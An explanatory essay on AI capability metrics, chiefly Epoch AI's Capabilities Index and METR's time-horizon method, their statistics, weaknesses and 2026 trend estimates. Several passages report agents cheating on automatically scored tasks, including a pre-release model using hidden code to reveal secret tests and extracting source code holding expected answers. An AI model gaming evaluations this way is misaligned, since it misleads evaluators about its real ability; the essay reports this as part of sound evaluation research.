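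Ability and difficulty can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues searched for the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This works because researchers have run some of the same models on different benchmarks. When the same models have taken an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. A 2023 model and a 2026 model can then be compared on the same scale even if they never attempted the same task.

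### The speed-up since 2024

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models without reasoning, starting with GPT-4, it rose by 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Extending the faster trend to the start of September 2026 gives about 165, and GPT-6 Astra then scored 166.

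The size of the speed-up depends on how one divides the data. GPT-4 is about three points above the line for models without reasoning, so starting with it makes the early period look slower. When Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, it found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, but it warned that the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

Ho and colleagues likewise found that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. That date doesn't quite fit the usual explanation, that reasoning models caused the speedup, because the first of them came out five months later. Their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

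Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), is more convincing. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the rest. On three of four measures, including the ECI, the best description was one straight line for models without reasoning and a line two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

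The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data with which to detect a change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so they are much better evidence of a speed-up in coding than in work generally.

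### What a point is worth

An ECI score is meaningful only relative to other scores, because the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty, for example, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rise from 140 to 150 is equivalent to one from 100 to 110 in the fitted curves, but the two may not save people the same amount of work.

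The scores are also less precise than they look. Fable 5's 162 has a 90% interval from 159 to 166, which includes the scores of several rivals. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The choice of benchmarks affects the scores too. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

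A single overall score also doesn't show what a model is good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but behind it by 164 to 167 on software benchmarks alone. The two companies' newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since moved to the top of the index. Hong (2026) tried both on Epoch AI's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the group's standard for an employee.

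When Epoch AI launched the index, it reported that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of the length of task that models can handle. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months, if the relationship still holds for models that score well above the ones it was based on.

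## Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

An ECI score shows which of two models is stronger, but not which tasks a person could give to a model that scores 160. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on a set of tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and calculated each model's 50% time horizon from the results.

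### Timing the people

The original suite had 170 tasks, which take a person between one second and 30 hours. The shortest 66 are single steps, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes about three seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of self-contained software tasks. A typical one takes 56 minutes, in which a person works out conversion rules from examples of the same data in two formats and writes a script that applies them. The last seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems, and METR counts each as eight hours.

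METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they did the tasks, and asked them to finish as quickly as possible. They had about five years' experience on average, and generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

A task's human completion time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For n attempts, this is the nth root of the product of their times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person therefore affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, estimates in a January note for METR (2026) that ordinary averages would have made the times about 25% longer.

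### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks, to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts every task in the main suite several times, up to a limit on tokens and time. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task. METR now uses six, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A program scores each run. Some tasks have graded scores, which METR converts to pass or fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance. On an HCAST task, the agent has to reach the same target as the people did. On a RE-Bench task, it has to match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

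An agent can also cheat when scoring is automatic. If it has to make a program faster, for example, it might find the expected answer in a file and print it without computing anything. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. They also check that the model didn't fail only because it ran out of tokens. All this takes at least a week or two, although the thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day.

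### From pass rates to a time horizon

Let p be the probability that a model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. For each model, METR fits the curve

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where log is the natural logarithm. The quantity p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Every time the human completion time doubles, the log of the odds falls by β, which controls how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The other parameter, α, is the log of the odds on a one-minute task.

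The fitting program finds the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

To get the 50% horizon, set p to 0.5. The odds are then 1 and their logarithm is zero, so α = β × log₂(t) and

t₅₀ = 2^(α ÷ β)

For the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.386. That gives log₂(t) = (α − 1.386) ÷ β, which is the same as

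t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.386 ÷ β)

For 99%, the odds are 99 and the logarithm is 4.595, which takes the place of 1.386.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope β of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is 60 × 2^(−2.31), or about 12 minutes. Its 99% horizon is 60 × 2^(−7.66), or about 18 seconds. The same curve gives these predictions for other task lengths.

| Human completion time | Predicted success |
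|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 99% |
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. (METR's formulas use the natural logarithm of t as well, so the same slope would appear there as 0.87.)

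A 50% chance on one-hour tasks is an average, and a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could tell in advance which tasks were in the first group could delegate those with confidence, but the time horizon doesn't help identify them.

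To see how much the result depends on the particular tasks in the suite, METR draws random samples of the task families, tasks and runs, refits the curve to each sample, and reports the range that contains 95% of the estimates. The ranges are wide. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

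The 18 seconds in the table come from the assumed shape of the curve. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length to measure a 99% horizon properly. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only three of the 300, so a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR's entire suite had 228 tasks in early 2026, ranging from seconds to 30 hours.

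METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. Its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the true horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, which is reasonable but untested.

Even the 80% horizon can mislead, because the curve has only two parameters and can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a new model does better on the hardest tasks and no better on the rest, the curve gets flatter and can cross the 80% line at a shorter task length. In a METR note, Kwa concedes that the 80% figure was "kind of an afterthought".

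A further problem is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty (Moss 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*). A model's 80% horizon can therefore mean either the length at which it completes a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it completes 80% of all attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The second length is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. Moss finds that allowing for this variation changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive because, at that length, the unusually easy tasks roughly balance the unusually hard ones.

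### Failed attempts and guessed times

People made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and only 286 succeeded. METR excludes the failed attempts from its time estimates. This probably makes the tasks look shorter than they are, since someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. Kwa replies that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

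*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* draws a different conclusion from the same failures. It proposes comparing a model's success rate on long tasks with people's actual success rate instead of a fixed 50%. This seems fairer in principle, since nobody expects people to succeed every time either. But METR plays down its data on human success because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. A model could therefore match their success rate and still be far less reliable than an employee.

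When nobody has attempted a task, or too few people have succeeded, METR has no usable time and relies on an expert's estimate. Such estimates covered 29% of the enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and a much higher share of its long tasks. When METR released that version in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The contributor of one HCAST task had already complained about its estimates in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. METR's data put the easy version of that task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

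In March 2026, Alexander Barry measured this noise in a note for METR. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably overestimates, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. This would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

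To estimate how much noise in the task times had raised the horizons, Barry added artificial noise, recorded how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured at the time, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 25–40%. The uncertainty is large because the method extrapolates beyond the data, and Barry couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

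*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons and doubling times. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

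The doubling time is stable because an error that affects all tasks by the same proportion cancels out. If every task takes 40% longer than METR thinks, every model's horizon is also 40% longer, and the doubling time stays the same. It changes only if METR misjudges long tasks by a different proportion than short ones.

Errors in the guessed times of long tasks affect the long-run trend less than short-run trends. From GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, the 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, which is nearly 12 doublings. If tasks of around two hours really took half as long as METR thought, there would have been nearly 11 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 9% longer. Over a recent stretch with only three doublings, the same error would leave two and make the doubling time 50% longer. Such errors are therefore a much bigger problem for claims that progress has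 recently sped up, as METR's Tom Cunningham has also pointed out.

ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that the public data can't rule out. If so, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### When the tasks run out

The suite has always had few tasks at the lengths that matter most. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original version had 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for most of 2025. METR responded by adding tasks, and in Time Horizon 1.1 the upper end of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times. But the best models soon became too capable for this version to measure well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities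 (again)*, counts 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

As a result, a handful of tasks can change a model's horizon by hours. About 15% of the suite is public, so Barry recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, in case models had seen them in training. Most models' 50% horizons hardly changed, but Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from four RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how noisy the results are.

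With so few hard tasks, the fitted slope also matters more. Suppose a model completes 80% of the two-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon is about ten hours, and with a slope of 0.9 it is just under six. If the suite had many six- to ten-hour tasks, the model's results on them would show which slope was right. Without them, the estimated 50% horizon depends on how steeply the curve falls among shorter tasks.

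METR's curve fitting contained a mistake that went unnoticed for about a year. The program used regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, and this made every slope slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallow slope moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks. When METR fixed the mistake in March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

Occasional failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on very short tasks and a model succeeds on only 90%, the program flattens the whole curve to make those failures less improbable. Barry demonstrated this by editing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

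Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Curves with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, so estimating a separate slope for each model may add more noise than information. Most of the alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons, though almost always within the range METR had already published. A 20% difference between the horizons of two strong models is therefore very weak evidence for ranking one above the other. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

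### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 26 models and 228 tasks. They replaced the formula with

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

Here f converts human time into difficulty for a model, and all the models share the same f. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. It can never slope downwards, so a longer task can't count as easier than a shorter one. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line.

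The spline was nearly straight over most of the range but nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. On average, then, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A straight line with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example would predict a tenfold drop in the odds of success between those two lengths.

Increases in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold, so they look equally large on METR's chart. By Nguyen and Fithian's estimate, the first was much easier, because a model that could handle three-minute tasks was already close to handling half-hour ones. Some of the progress in the GPT-4 period was therefore smaller than it looked when measured in minutes.

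To check that the spline wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group using curves fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and the splines did better than a straight line on all 12. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Several of those horizons changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% range. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

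Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, and these estimates, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how much models improved, but it is a less reliable guide to how many minutes of human work the improvement was worth, at least in the flat stretch. Nobody knows whether there are other flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where the suite had no tasks.

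In some other kinds of work, human time hardly predicts a model's success. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding, where METR itself found only a low correlation. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices, OpenAI found that better-paid jobs were no harder for its model, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

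### How failure builds up within a task

It is tempting to read the falling curve as a description of a single long job, with the agent more and more likely to have made a fatal mistake as the work goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple version of this in 2025, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts. Suppose an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

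p = 2^(−t ÷ h)

The half-life h is also the 50% horizon. Ord showed that this formula, with only one parameter per model, explained Kwa and colleagues' data well.

The choice of formula barely changes the 50% horizon but matters a lot at high reliability. With a half-life of 60 minutes, the 80% horizon is 19 minutes and the 99% horizon is 52 seconds, whereas the earlier example gave 12 minutes at 80% and 18 seconds at 99%. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would imply. In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in response and concluded that an agent's risk of failure, or hazard rate, declines as the task goes on. This would be encouraging for long projects, since an agent that got through the first few hours would be less likely to fail afterwards.

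Zhao shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, half of all tasks might be hard for a model, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half might be easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, while the risk within each task is constant.

| Human completion time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
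| 10 minutes | 50% | 99% | 74% |
| 20 minutes | 25% | 98% | 61% |
| 30 minutes | 13% | 97% | 55% |

Lengthening tasks from zero to 10 minutes makes 26% of attempts fail. The next 10 minutes eliminate about 18% of the remaining attempts, and the 10 after that about 11% of those still left. The risk seems to fall only because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes. Zhao proves that the kind of curve METR usually fits is compatible even with a risk that rises during each task.

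Repeated runs can test whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds at a task twice as long. In the table, two runs of a 10-minute task both succeed 25% of the time if the task is hard and about 98% if it is easy. The average is 61%, the same as the overall success rate on 20-minute tasks. If two runs both succeed more often than this rule predicts, the chance of failure must be growing faster than in proportion to the length of the task.

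In METR's data, a language model gets the same result on every run of a task 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that the figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and the straight-line model were right. Zhao applied the two-run test to METR's data and found no language model for which it clearly indicated a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the original data, it pointed to a rising risk.

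This second result is fragile. In Time Horizon 1.1, the test indicates a rising risk for nine of the ten strongest models when it includes all the tasks, but for none of them when it includes only the tasks on which METR timed people. The result also depends on Zhao's assumption that repeated runs of a task are independent. If something affects several runs at once, such as a fault in the testing equipment, their outcomes will agree more often and the risk will appear to rise.

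The risk may also rise because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as difficult for a model from the start. METR's data can't separate this from mistakes that pile up, because each task appears at only one length. An experiment could separate them by running agents on the first hour, the first two hours and the whole of the same job. Until someone does this on a large scale, the time horizon is better read as a comparison between different tasks than as the point in a job at which an agent goes wrong.

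### What a time horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the model spends on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing many small jobs in a row. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them separately.

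A model's horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs it can do, and an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean it can do a full day of anyone's job. METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and no colleagues to consult. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. Using the same method, METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work people can hand over. Kwa points out that even if an agent needs help half as often, each remaining failure may be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

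Finally, the person being timed is skilled but new to the code. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity on a small set of real repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A repair that counts as a one-hour task by this standard might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon may therefore save the maintainer very little time, especially if it gets the repair wrong in half of its attempts.

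Measuring a task by how long it takes one person may stop making sense for tasks of several weeks. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that very few jobs are year-long tasks in the way that fixing one bug is a one-hour task. Most large software projects break down into pieces of a few weeks each, which different people can do at the same time. If agents could divide up the work and keep good records, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead.

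METR has added tasks to its suite. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. The lengths of those long tasks are again estimates.

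## How the time horizon has grown

In 2022, GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a 50% time horizon of under a minute. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's was about five hours. METR measured the earlier models on its first suite. In January 2026 it released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-measured 14 of its 33 models. The table gives METR's estimates for seven models, with 95% ranges for the revised suite.

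| Model | Released | 50% horizon, first suite | 50% horizon, revised suite | 95% range, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | Under 1 min | Not measured | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 min | 5 min | 3–10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
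| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |

METR gives no figure for GPT-3.5 on the revised suite because it would have had to change its scaffold substantially to run the model. The figures for the strongest models may be up to 20% too high, since METR published them before it corrected its curve-fitting program in March 2026.

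GPT-3.5's time horizon covered single steps, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. GPT-4's covered tasks that take a person about a minute, such as looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon reached the 56 minutes needed for the data-conversion script, and o3's reached the roughly two hours needed for the rent script. Opus 4.5's was still shorter than the eight hours needed for METR's machine learning research problems.

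When METR announced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at about an hour. But METR judged in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the best agents still couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

Horizons at 80% success were much shorter than those at 50%. On the first suite, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4, according to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Between o3 and GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by about half and the 80% horizon by a quarter, but the 80% estimates are noisy and only five minutes apart, so they don't show that reliability improved more slowly.

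### The average from 2022 to 2025

The average doubling time between two models is the time between their releases divided by the number of doublings:

doubling time = months between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

If GPT-3.5's time horizon was one minute, Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is 8.3 doublings in 44 months, or one every 5.3 months. If GPT-3.5's horizon was 30 seconds, there was one more doubling and the average is 4.8 months. Both averages compare results on different tasks, because GPT-3.5's figure comes from the older suite. Using the older suite's estimate for Opus 4.5 as well makes little difference, since 289 minutes is still 8.2 doublings from one minute.

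The horizon grew very unevenly. On the revised suite, it rose from 3.5 to 5 minutes in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which is half a doubling. In the next 18 months it doubled six times, or about once every 93 days.

Some of that sudden growth probably comes from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, which a model could cross with only a modest improvement. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch, and between its release and Opus 4.5's, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, or every 130 days if the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged. Both rates are clearly faster than the average since 2022, so the flat stretch doesn't explain all of the speed-up.

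### Doubling times by period

METR fits a line to the horizons of all the models that were the best available when they came out, so its estimate of growth doesn't depend on just two models. It plots the horizons on a scale where each doubling covers the same distance, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than a constant gain in minutes or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a particular date.

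| Models included | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Growth per year (first suite, revised suite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using old figures for models before 2023 | 3.6×, 3.6× |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6×, 6.9× |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days | 10×, 17× |

The last column is calculated as 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days. Over a year, doubling every 109 days multiplies the horizon by 10, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17, so even a small difference in doubling time matters. A commentary on the revised suite, *METR Time Horizons*, describes the recent pace as about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

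Growth has sped up on both suites, but estimates for shorter periods depend more on a few models. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. Five months later, METR estimated a doubling time of 109 days on the same suite for the whole period since 2024. That estimate also included GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5, both released in November 2025.

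METR gives no range for its two estimates of the doubling time since 2024. They are based on less than two years of model releases, so they are much less certain than the 196-day estimate, which covers nearly seven years. But the 196-day estimate is a poor guide to the recent pace because it includes the slower growth before 2024.

### How new tasks changed the trend

The estimated doubling time for 2023 to 2025 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because METR changed the tasks. The models behind the two estimates were mostly the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 of the 155 it kept. Of the altered tasks, 27 had a new description, 13 had a new human time estimate, and 13 had both. METR usually removed or altered a task because its description was confusing, its scoring was wrong, or a model could easily cheat on it.

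The revision lowered the horizon estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. The estimate fell by 35% for the original GPT-4 and by 57% for a later version, while it rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Opus 4.5. Over the 986 days between the original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the first suite and 6.5 times on the revised one. Changing the suite therefore shortened the average doubling time for that period from 172 to 151 days.

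The estimate for the period since 2019 didn't change, because METR had no revised figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused the old ones. The revision lowered GPT-4's figure and raised those of recent models, so the points fit a single straight line slightly less well.

METR also switched to new software for running the agents, which could have changed the scores by itself. To check, it ran five models on the first suite with both the old and new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9 minutes to 6 and o3's from 94 to 78, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the revised tasks, each of the three models that METR ran with both had nearly the same horizon either way. METR therefore attributes only a small part of the change to the software.

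The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old range of 129 to 211 days. As METR points out, this is only limited reassurance, because the range describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and about two-thirds of the revised suite came from the first one. Replacing the other third shortened the doubling time by 21%, while ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times changed it by less than 10%.

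METR considers the revised suite better overall, but it had no strict rule for which tasks to include. It says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. The doubling time therefore depends partly on METR's choice of tasks, and someone who chose different but equally sensible tasks could get a doubling time a fifth longer or shorter.

### The 2026 models outgrow the suite

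The revised suite was nearly too easy within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours; Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The two models' estimates imply a doubling in about two months, but their ranges overlap so much that the true gain could have been much smaller or larger.

Much of the suite was too easy to measure how good Opus 4.6 was. The model succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes and 94% on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, according to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Those 82 tasks are more than a third of the suite, and the model's results on them are almost no evidence of whether it can do ten hours of work. The post called for tasks of 16 hours to five days.

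METR continued to add models to its chart through the spring, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By the summer it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR doesn't promise to cover every important model, so a gap in the chart isn't evidence that progress had paused.

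Cheating made the measurements even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model used hidden code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR reported that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted these attempts.

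Suppose, for example, that a model attempts 19 long tasks, solves 10 honestly, cheats on 5 and fails 4. Its success rate is 53% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the five tasks are left out, and 79% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what the model did, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those five tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available.

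### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published an update on 20 November 2026, and its full title adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". On tasks that a program can check, the time horizon was still growing exponentially, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. These figures come from The Information's coverage, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

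A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or roughly tenfold growth a year. On the revised suite, METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023, so this growth is slower than the first and faster than the second. These differences don't show that progress slowed or sped up in 2026, because METR had changed the tasks again.

The horizon apparently kept growing at about the pace of 2024 and 2025 well after it passed the limit of the previous suite. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 7.5 times the 5 hours 20 minutes of Opus 4.5. That is 2.9 doublings in a little over nine months, or one every 3.2 months.

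GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is less certain than the 2-hour horizon METR measured for o3, because most of the human times in the new suite are experts' estimates. If the experts systematically guessed twice the true length for week-long tasks, the horizon would be nearer 20 hours. It would then have doubled 1.9 times since Opus 4.5, or once every 4.9 months, which is close to the average since 2022 rather than unusually fast.

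The horizon at 80% success is even less clear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticises a method that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which looks too long next to METR's results. For earlier models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio still held and the 50% horizon was about 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours. METR's own measurements deserve more weight because the conversion extends a relationship found in weaker models.

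### Judgement tasks

METR also tested whether models were improving at the parts of AI research that a program can't check. In one task, a model had to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then scored. The task resembles the researchers' own work, where they must decide what is worth measuring and notice how a test might mislead them. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

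METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". None of the designs was useful to METR, so its bar must be lower than producing an evaluation its researchers would adopt.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can compare a model's scores with those of human experts, but it can't determine whether the experts were right. In programming, by contrast, running the code can show that a model is right even if everyone disagrees with it.

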